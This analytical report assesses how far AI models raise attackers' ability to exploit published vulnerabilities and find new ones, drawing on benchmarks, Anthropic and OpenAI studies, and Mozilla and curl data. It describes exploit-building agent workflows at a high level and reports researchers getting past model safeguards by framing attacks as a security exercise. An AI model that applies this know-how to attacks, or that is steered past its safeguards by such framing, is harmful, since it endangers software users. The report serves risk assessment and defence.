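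AI helped most with functions that implement standard published algorithms. Experts using it got through these up to 2.4 times faster than experts without it, but took at least three times as long on two functions written specially for the study. This difference loosely resembles the one between published and unreported flaws. However, a standard algorithm probably appears many times in a model's training data, whereas a recent CVE may not appear at all.

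Participants got the worst results from a button that prompted the AI to find vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the AI had suggested, and spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. People who used the button more tended to score lower. In its own summary of the study, EURECOM calls vulnerability detection the "worst use" of AI.

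That verdict is uncertain because participants pressed the button only 34 times in 1,517 uses of AI, and they chose when to press it. Those who were already lost might have been more likely to try it, so the low score could be a cause of the button-pressing as much as a result. EURECOM also writes that AI suggestions sent participants after false leads in about 20% of sessions. The paper itself reports errors in 20 of 96 write-ups, half of those 20 by people working without AI, and attributes only the three imaginary flaws to the AI's suggestions.

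*Hacking with AI* (2024), an older assessment by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found a similar contrast. It describes an experiment suggesting that AI could help novice hackers write working code and commands more quickly. At the time, language models did not appear to beat existing tools at finding vulnerabilities. Both studies give some support to the view that AI helps less with this, but only for models that are now well out of date. Mozilla's far more favourable judgement concerns a much later generation of models.

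AI can also make experts slower. EURECOM compares its findings with a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. They spent much of the extra time checking, correcting or undoing the AI's work. EURECOM's experts were not slower overall, but some similarly lost time investigating nonexistent flaws that the AI had reported.

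### Teams that chose their own tools

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition in November 2025, had far more participants but provides a weaker comparison. Hack The Box, the training company that ran it, published the results in its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*. 120 teams with human-supervised AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges.

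Hack The Box's headline result is that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. It divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. Challenges that almost nobody solves can have a large effect on such an average. For example, if 50% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 3% and 0.5% solve another, the ratios are 1.25 and 6. These average 3.6, yet the AI teams solve only 1.3 times as many challenges per team. Among NeuroGrid teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

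The choice between ratios and differences also changes how AI's help appears to vary with difficulty. Hack The Box reports a ratio of 2.40 on Very Easy challenges, 3.89 on Medium ones and 2.97 on Hard ones, and concludes that the advantage peaks in the middle. But the solve rates on Very Easy challenges were 42.6% with AI and 19.1% without, a difference of 23.5 percentage points, while on Easy ones they were 20.1% and 5.9%, a difference of 14.2 points. The difference shrank between these two levels even though the ratio grew. The two measures could also disagree in a trial that compared known and new flaws, since people without AI will probably succeed less often on the new ones.

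The advantage also shrank among stronger teams, to 1.69 times in the top 5%. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, that comparison included only six AI teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Three challenges went unsolved by all the AI teams.

Reports conflict on whether AI teams were faster than human-only teams. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster among teams that solved a challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Hack The Box used median times, so a few very slow AI teams could explain part of the difference. Both report that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human-only teams.

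The main problem is that teams chose whether to use AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in another Hack The Box competition, held in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. So only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th had one. Agents may have lifted teams into the top 25, or strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them. If strong teams were also quicker to adopt AI in NeuroGrid, some of the AI teams' advantage came from their members' skill. Comparing the top 5% of each group doesn't solve this, because it selects teams by their results after they have already used the AI.

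NeuroGrid still helps test the assumption that everyone who has an agent will share its success. Even on Very Easy challenges, more than half of the AI teams failed on average, although the best team solved nearly every challenge in the competition. Teams used different agents and kept trying for different lengths of time, so these results do not measure *d*, but they suggest that in late 2025 an agent's best performance was a poor guide to what its typical user would achieve. The agents in RAND's retest were newer and apparently needed less from the people running them.

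### Known and new flaws

A search up to December 2026 found no trial with human participants that reports uplift separately for published and unreported flaws, though one may exist. NeuroGrid reports results by difficulty and by field, such as forensics or secure coding, but neither grouping shows whether a flaw was public.

Two other studies from 2026 each have part of the design. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* uses undisclosed vulnerabilities and varies how much information it supplies about the task, but its participants are AI agents. The researchers also picked software in their own areas of expertise, so the results may not carry over to other programs.

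*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) tests people on defence rather than attack. Each participant repairs two vulnerable programs by hand and two with AI, with 30 minutes for each. The researchers withhold the type and location of the flaw, so participants have to find it before they can fix it, and hidden tests catch repairs that only appear to work. If some participants received the type and location at the start, the same design could separate AI's help in finding the flaw from its help in repairing it.

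## How much does AI help turn a published vulnerability into an exploit?

In studies, AI agents working alone can now build exploits from many of the patches that researchers give them, often within hours and for roughly $1,000 to $2,000 per success. Skilled people have typically needed weeks. But these studies had no human participants, and many used software that lacked some of its usual protections.

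### Why the gain might be largest for known flaws

A patch narrows an agent's search to a few lines of code and lets the agent check its own work. The agent can run each attempt on the old and new versions of the program, and if only the old one breaks, the attempt has probably hit the right flaw. Agents work by trial and error, so a quick and reliable check helps them a great deal. Someone hunting for an unreported flaw can't make this comparison because there is no corrected version.

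Speed also matters more with a known flaw, because the number of vulnerable systems shrinks as people update. Suppose that each week, half of the remaining unpatched websites that use Larkview, the fictional image library, install the fix. The share still open after *t* weeks is

$$s(t) = 2^{-t}$$

An attacker who needs four weeks to build an exploit can use it on 6% of the sites, while one who needs six hours can use it on 98%. A trial that counted only whether each attacker eventually succeeded would not measure this difference.

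Xiao and colleagues argue that scarce skill was also the main obstacle to exploiting N-days. If so, AI should help more with this step than with any other part of an attack. Their study at Anthropic is a good test of this because it follows the same flaws from patch to crash to working exploit.

### Anthropic's N-day study

Xiao and colleagues gave versions of Anthropic's models without safeguards 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They chose Windows flaws that postdated the models' knowledge cutoffs. The strongest model they tested was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

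For Firefox, each model worked on an isolated Linux system with a command line, a text editor and no internet. It received the public code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not receive the security advisory or the original bug report. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to three million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

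Mythos Preview made a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, made proofs of concept for 11 flaws, and the older Opus 4.5 made them for 2.

The researchers then gave the models successful proofs of concept and asked for working exploits. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none.

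Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so the models got the compiled files from before and after each patch, a machine-made reconstruction of the older code, a comparison of the changed functions, and Microsoft's short advisory. The models could also run programs as an ordinary user on a live copy of Windows. A proof of concept had to crash the whole machine, and an exploit had to give the ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, an account with full control. The graders rebuilt each submission, ran it on a fresh machine, and used another AI model to look for cheating.

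Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws and took full control with eight. Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each, but none of the three took full control. Mythos Preview produced all 18 crashes within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

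Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of the 14 and took full control with at least one. Trial designers therefore can't assume that a vendor's rating, which reflects what human attackers can do, predicts how hard a task is for AI.

The reported times make the work look a little faster than it would be for an attacker. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues time each flaw separately and report the fastest successful attempt of three. Eight exploits in 12 hours therefore means the slowest took 12 hours, and an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once to match this.

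Allowing three attempts also raises the success count. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^3 \approx 66\%$$

A person in a trial might give up after the first failure. Stronger models make this less likely because they succeed more consistently. When the researchers gave three models 50 attempts at a proof of concept for each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

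Eight of the 21 Windows patches, which covered two months, led to full control, so Xiao and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. But an attacker doesn't need an exploit for every patch. Eight in two months would provide about four new ways each month to take over a Windows machine, as long as the attacker could already run programs on it as an ordinary user.

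### Why a crash is far from an exploit

A file that overwrites something important with junk is enough to crash Larkview. To take control, an attacker has to choose what the program overwrites and what it writes there. Operating systems make this difficult by loading programs at random places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where anything is. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, also has a sandbox meant to stop a corrupted object from reaching the rest of the program's memory.

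*ExploitBench*, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, measures how far a model gets through this process. It uses 41 published flaws in V8, with the engine's default defences switched on. The model receives a short description and the patch, but no proof of concept. It gets three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use per run. Automatic checks test for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own instructions. The table shows the number of flaws for which each of three models reached each stage in the main runs.

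| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered almost three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview, but got past the sandbox on fewer than a tenth as many. Part of the reason is that chances multiply along a chain. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of passing each step and another has a 60% chance. After one step, the stronger model is 1.5 times as likely to have succeeded. After five, the chances are

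$$0.9^5 \approx 59\% \qquad 0.6^5 \approx 8\%$$

and the stronger model is more than seven times as likely to have succeeded. The real steps also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and two other models mostly stopped at the sandbox, often with plenty of their 300 rounds left, so more time alone would probably not have got them through.

Anthropic reports an even larger gap on an earlier set of Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times when the company repeated the experiment. Epoch AI points out that many older tests couldn't measure the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum.

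Including a second set of runs raises Mythos Preview's total on *ExploitBench* from 18 flaws to 21, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In those runs, the testing software reminded the model to check its progress, wrap up near the limit or keep going if it stopped early.

In the main runs, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run, failures included. That gives a cost per exploited flaw of

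$$\frac{41 \times 3 \times \$204}{18} \approx \$1{,}400$$

Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. The bounty is only a rough guide to what human labour costs, but it suggests the model was already much cheaper than an expert for the flaws it could exploit.

### What happens when the defences are on

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software and starts one step later, because it gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. To succeed, the agent must run code it shouldn't be able to run and use it to retrieve a secret. Wang and colleagues count only exploits that use the assigned flaw.

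With a two-hour limit and the adjustable defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and the other four models exploited at most 15 each. The time limit held back the strongest model more than the weaker ones. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well past the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

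The researchers then switched on standard defences and repeated the tasks that the models had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 (about 5% of the 898 flaws), and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21 (about 2%). Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without the defences and 2.1 times as many with them.

The drop depended on the target. With defences on, Mythos Preview still exploited 17 of the 38 V8 flaws it had solved without them, but only 25 of the 107 flaws in ordinary programs. A trial that left defences off to make its tasks manageable could therefore greatly overstate what participants could do to a real system, by an amount that would vary with the software used.

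### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The benchmark's percentages seem to count stages reached, so a model that scores 78.5% hasn't necessarily taken control with 78.5% of the flaws. According to the security company FireCompass, GPT-5.5 scored 34% in Anthropic's June results, yet in the benchmark's main runs it didn't run its own code with any of the 41 flaws. However the percentages are counted, Astra's score of 100% means it succeeded with all the flaws.

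On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, more than twice Mythos Preview's 17%, although OpenAI removed the time limit. Wang and colleagues warn that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, so Astra's success rate on the exploitable ones may be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. OpenAI lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, but that score comes from Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

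OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have learned about the older flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on these, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with a looser limit on turns. The fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much Astra remembered, because the new test also required exploits against official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit under the rules.

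In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported results on a much larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user greater control of the system. If each exploit used a different vulnerability from that set, the model exploited 55% of the vulnerabilities it reproduced. For the strongest models, turning a crash into an exploit no longer looks like the barrier it was for most models in the spring.

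However, ordinary users usually can't get exploits from these models just by asking. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking help, compared with 95.0% for a version restricted to trusted defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement: anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos. A trial that gives participants an unrestricted model measures what they could do if the safeguards failed, or if a model of the same strength became freely available.

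The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models whose weights anyone can download with models whose weights companies keep private. Recent open models performed about as well as private ones released four to seven months earlier.

### A complete browser

Several of these tests used only part of a browser. Xiao and colleagues ran Firefox's JavaScript engine as a separate program to make results easier to check, and *ExploitBench* did the same with V8. Cheng and colleagues compare the highest stage of *ExploitBench* to controlling one browser tab. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections, which often takes another flaw.

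Choosing targets that are easy to grade may also favour AI. Xiao and colleagues chose Windows flaws that let an ordinary user gain more control, because a simple command can confirm success. An agent can use the same command to check its progress. Flaws with less obvious effects, such as leaking a little data under rare conditions, might be harder for it to exploit.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, is the strongest reply to these objections. It tested GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, against the complete Firefox browser, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM 5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own comparison on *ExploitBench*.

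GLM 5.3 built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

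The result is less clear-cut as evidence about known flaws because the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability, and because similar attacks on Chrome failed even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

An attacker with a working page still has to attract victims to it and avoid detection. But together, the Firefox results make it hard to dismiss AI's success with N-days as a product of simplified tests.

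### Does the person need any expertise?

Xiao and colleagues write that an operator could do this "with no specialized expertise", but their study had no operators. Specialists picked fixes they already knew were for security flaws, collected the right software versions, prepared the Windows code for the models, and built machines that made crashes easy to see. They also set up graders to catch false successes and merged duplicate exploits.

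A novice would need to do much of this or get the agent to do it. That may well be possible, given how little guidance RAND's agent needed for its tasks. But those tasks came with a prepared target, whereas a novice with a list of this month's patches has to choose one and set up a system to test the exploit on.

Ament and colleagues set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but their $1,000 figure for Firefox covers only an attack made after the preparation was done. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including experiments and building a realistic test environment, which comes to more than $16,000 for each of six versions. An attacker wouldn't need to repeat all of their research, and if someone shared a working setup, the next user might pay little more than the $1,000.

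*ExploitBench* hints at what an unskilled person might add. In its second set of runs, automatic reminders told the model to test what it had or not to give up, which anyone could do. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13 without them, but got past the sandbox on only one, down from two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on only eight flaws with reminders, down from 16, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. Encouragement seems to help some models with the early stages of an exploit, but it doesn't replace the skill needed to finish one.

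Wang and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers could complete an agent's partial work. In the Windows tests, Opus 4.8 came close to a working exploit several times. It had ways to read and change memory and to find where the kernel was, but it couldn't combine them. With a model at this level, experts could gain more than novices, the reverse of what the trials with 2025 chatbots found. Once the model can finish alone, novices may gain more, because they start with almost no chance of success.

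The earlier formula gives a rough idea of the size. Mythos Preview took full control with eight of the 21 Windows flaws, or 38%. If almost no novices could do this unaided, and half of those with the model handed the task over properly, uplift would be about

$$0.5 \times (0.38 - 0) = 0.19$$

or 19 percentage points. Nobody has measured that half, and the 38% allows the model three attempts.

For experts, AI's uplift would depend heavily on the deadline. A control group of experts might produce few exploits in a day but many in three months, so uplift in the success rate would shrink as the trial allowed more time. Xiao and colleagues' comparison with the past doesn't settle how fast experts are without AI. They mention that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, but its makers used a leaked exploit that somebody else had built, so the 59 days don't show how long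 the exploit took to write.

These results suggest that AI can do much of the hard work of exploiting a known flaw. They don't show that AI helps more with known flaws than with unreported ones, because that would require the same comparison for unreported flaws.

### When an exploit is already public

An attacker who already has working exploit code doesn't need AI to write it, but AI could help adapt it. Wang and colleagues explain that small changes to a Linux kernel's version or settings can require a different approach, so an exploit that works on one machine may fail on another. An agent could also test public exploits and discard the fakes, though none of these studies measured how much time that would save.

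AI can also make a public exploit more reliable. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw from 2023 whose known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit had discussed but rejected as too complicated.

Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one chance before a crash alerts the defender. Suppose a public exploit for Larkview works on 20% of attempts, and participants use AI to raise this to 95%. In a trial that let participants retry for eight hours, almost everyone would succeed with or without AI, so uplift would be close to zero. If only the first attempt counted, uplift would be 75 percentage points.

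Existing benchmarks provide little evidence about this kind of help. ExploitGym's graders reject an agent's work if it merely reproduces a known public exploit. That is sensible in a test of whether the agent can build an exploit itself, but a copy would be enough for a criminal.

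## How much does AI help find vulnerabilities nobody has reported?

AI agents have found serious flaws in software that experts and automated tools had searched for decades. It is less clear whether AI helps people more with finding new flaws than with exploiting known ones. The main studies had no human control groups, and the largest counts of new flaws are partly due to companies paying for extra searching.

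### The case for discovery

The argument that AI helps most with unreported flaws rests on how hard they are to find without it. Given enough weeks, a skilled person can often exploit a flaw from its patch, but may search a whole program for months without finding anything serious. Even an AI that finds such flaws only some of the time would therefore produce uplift.

Searching is also easy to divide. An attacker can give each file of a program to a separate copy of an agent, and only one copy has to succeed. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.3% chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one does is

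$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 95\%$$

Building an exploit is harder to divide than searching for vulnerabilities, because each step depends on the one before and a thousand copies of an AI model may all get stuck at the same defence. People can split up a search too, but few organisations could hire a thousand reviewers for an afternoon.

### One agent per file

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in open-source programs. The researchers put each program on an isolated system with its source code and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the most promising, and ran the program to check whether suspected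 flaws were real. A final agent reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines over a network. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had tested heavily by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. It also wrote an exploit for this flaw within several hours, with no help after the first request.

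Anthropic chose these examples. Carlini and colleagues report thousands more high- or critical-severity flaws, but outsiders could check very few of them because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by the April 2026 announcement.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. That figure makes discovery sound almost free, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The researchers made a thousand runs for just under $20,000 in total, or about $20 each, and only one found a flaw this serious. If that rate is typical, the expected cost of finding one is

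$$\frac{\text{cost per run}}{\text{chance of success per run}} = \frac{\$20}{0.001} = \$20{,}000$$

One success is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, and the $20,000 also paid for several dozen lesser findings. Still, that figure is a much better guide to what an attacker would have to spend than $50 is.

Many of the flaws the model found did not lead to a usable attack. Carlini and colleagues expect the FFmpeg flaw to be hard to exploit. The model also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them even after several thousand scans. It did better with local attacks, combining two to four Linux flaws at a time to give an ordinary user full control. Exploitation was still the limiting step against the best-defended targets, as the colleague Ptacek quotes had expected.

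The closest thing to evidence about human uplift is an anecdote. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many such attempts failed, and engineers at an AI company are unusually good at running agents. But the engineers apparently contributed little beyond the request, which suggests that a novice might not need to know where to look.

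### Firefox's backlog

Mozilla has published the most detailed figures from a single product. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 and that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws identified with Mythos Preview.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outside researchers reported 41 of the 423. Besides the 271 attributed to Mythos Preview, Mozilla found another 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for roughly 308 of the month's fixes, or 73%.

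The older methods account for about 37 fixes, more than Mozilla used to make in a month from all sources combined, so part of the increase seems to come from Mozilla searching harder by every available means. Mozilla credits more capable models and much better techniques for running them. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false positives to be practical. The newer agents could write a test, run it, and discard a suspected bug if the test didn't support it.

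The monthly comparison also makes AI look better than it is because April's total includes a backlog of flaws that had built up over Firefox's whole history, some of them 15 or 20 years old. We shouldn't expect later months to match it. A fairer comparison, which nobody has made, would give human experts the same old code and the same budget.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. But it bases a high rating on the kind of crash a flaw causes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether the flaw can be used in an attack. Some of the reports also assume that an attacker has already taken over the restricted part of the browser that displays web pages, and the agent could alter that part's code to simulate this. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, so the 180 can't be counted as separate ways to do it.

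### Windows without the source code

Vulnerabilities are harder to find in closed-source software such as Windows. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent built for such software at the University of Illinois. The agent found 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in background services and 8 in kernel drivers. Microsoft has issued CVE numbers for 23 of them and paid $203,000 in bounties, which makes these findings easier to trust than a developer's count of its own model's reports.

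The researchers had already narrowed the search considerably. For the main experiments, they chose services that low-privilege programs could reach, favouring ones that others had not explored. They also told the agents to look for one kind of flaw, a memory error that occurs when two requests to a service interfere with each other.

In a test on 20 Windows components, the agents had to pick out 64 vulnerable functions from 379. Counting the best of three runs on each component, the Illinois agent found all 64 with either of two models. It raised two false alarms with one model and four with the other. With only basic analysis tools, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Claude Code found 49, with 17 false alarms. A conventional analysis program found at most 35.

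The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Lee and colleagues compiled their list of vulnerable functions from confirmed flaws that these same three agents had found and from earlier reports by other researchers. A flaw that everybody missed would not be on the list. The test is good evidence that agents beat the older software at this narrow job, but it can't show how many flaws remain.

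### More flaws, or more searching?

Anthropic gave Mozilla and other organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations that had used the model. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

The trouble is that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. The number of flaws found depends on both the amount of searching and how much each dollar finds:

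$$\text{flaws found} = \text{spending} \times \text{flaws found per dollar}$$

May's count was 3.62 times the baseline. If the organisations had tripled their spending on searches, the yield per dollar would have risen by only 21%, since 3.62 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.21. If they had spent no more than before, the whole increase would be due to better tools or methods. Epoch AI doesn't have the spending figures needed to determine how much of the increase came from higher spending. Simple division may also understate the model's contribution, because the easiest flaws are found first and tripling a budget seldom triples the number found.

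Some participants compared the models with human work. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models had been too. It thought the new model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. One of its main reasons was what had happened at curl.

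### One flaw in curl, then dozens

curl is a program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes how someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code for him in May. He is curl's lead developer and had expected a long list. He received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after several hours his team accepted one, of low severity. Of the others, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

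Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. Epoch AI inferred that these tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

Later events make that inference doubtful. In late May Stenberg expected curl to reach 30 published vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, counting 12 that were waiting for the next release. By November curl had confirmed 81, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. So about 50 came after a scan that had found just one. Some may be in code written since May, but curl clearly had not run out of flaws. Stenberg says outside researchers now use AI extensively, so AI probably helped find many of them. A single scan is evidently a poor measure of what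 AI can find in a program, and perhaps of what the same model could find with more attempts.

The November post also describes a scan by Anthropic's free service for open-source projects, which reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created a vulnerability. The scanner was therefore right 91% of the time if any real defect counts, and 11% if only accepted vulnerabilities do. The second figure is lower because the maintainers had recently tightened their criteria for a low-severity vulnerability. A trial that asks people to find flaws would have to define which ones count before it starts, because otherwise its judges could report either figure.

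### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that finding the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased didn't require an exceptional model. AISLE, which sells its own AI security system, gave eight models the piece of FreeBSD code containing one of these flaws. All eight models, including a small, cheap one, recognised it. Only one model fully explained the harder OpenBSD flaw, even though the question included a hint about the kind of arithmetic to consider.

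Showing a model the vulnerable code removes most of the search for the flaw. Suppose someone gives a model the one function in Larkview, the fictional image library, that reads an image's declared size, and asks whether anything is wrong. The model will probably notice that the function doesn't check the size. If it gets the whole library instead, it will find hundreds of functions without checks, most of them harmless because another part of the program has already checked the input. To find the flaw, it has to work out which missing check matters.

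False alarms also become much more of a problem. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models recognised the flaw in 18 of 18 tests but also reported one in 12 of 18 where they shouldn't have. Applied to a library of 1,000 files with a single flawed one, those rates would produce

$$1 + 999 \times \frac{12}{18} = 667 \text{ reports, of which 1 is real}$$

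Checking the reports at ten minutes each would take 111 hours, nearly three working weeks. Eighteen tests are too few to give a reliable rate, but the example shows why a model that catches every flaw in a quiz may be of little use in searching for unreported ones.

Tests on whole files have given mixed results. For *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the affected FreeBSD and OpenBSD files and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None found either flaw in eight runs each. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw, but both models only partly identified flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, an encryption library. Since the same models succeeded in one company's test and failed in the other's,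 the instructions and tools they were given probably matter a great deal.

AISLE has since answered the main objection by running small models across an entire codebase. *System Over Model* reports that they detected the FreeBSD flaw and led to the discovery of new bugs, which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. An independent test, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, supports part of this. It ran AISLE's software over about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open models. One of them found the flaw on a second attempt, but listed it among many false positives. Running a cheap model many times can catch flaws that a single run misses, but each run also adds false alarms that somebody has to sort through.

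AISLE has also made real discoveries. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three FreeBSD CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. In an April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic. Fort founded AISLE and chose the comparisons, and neither tally adjusts for how much each company spent. Still, the tallies make it hard to argue that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws.

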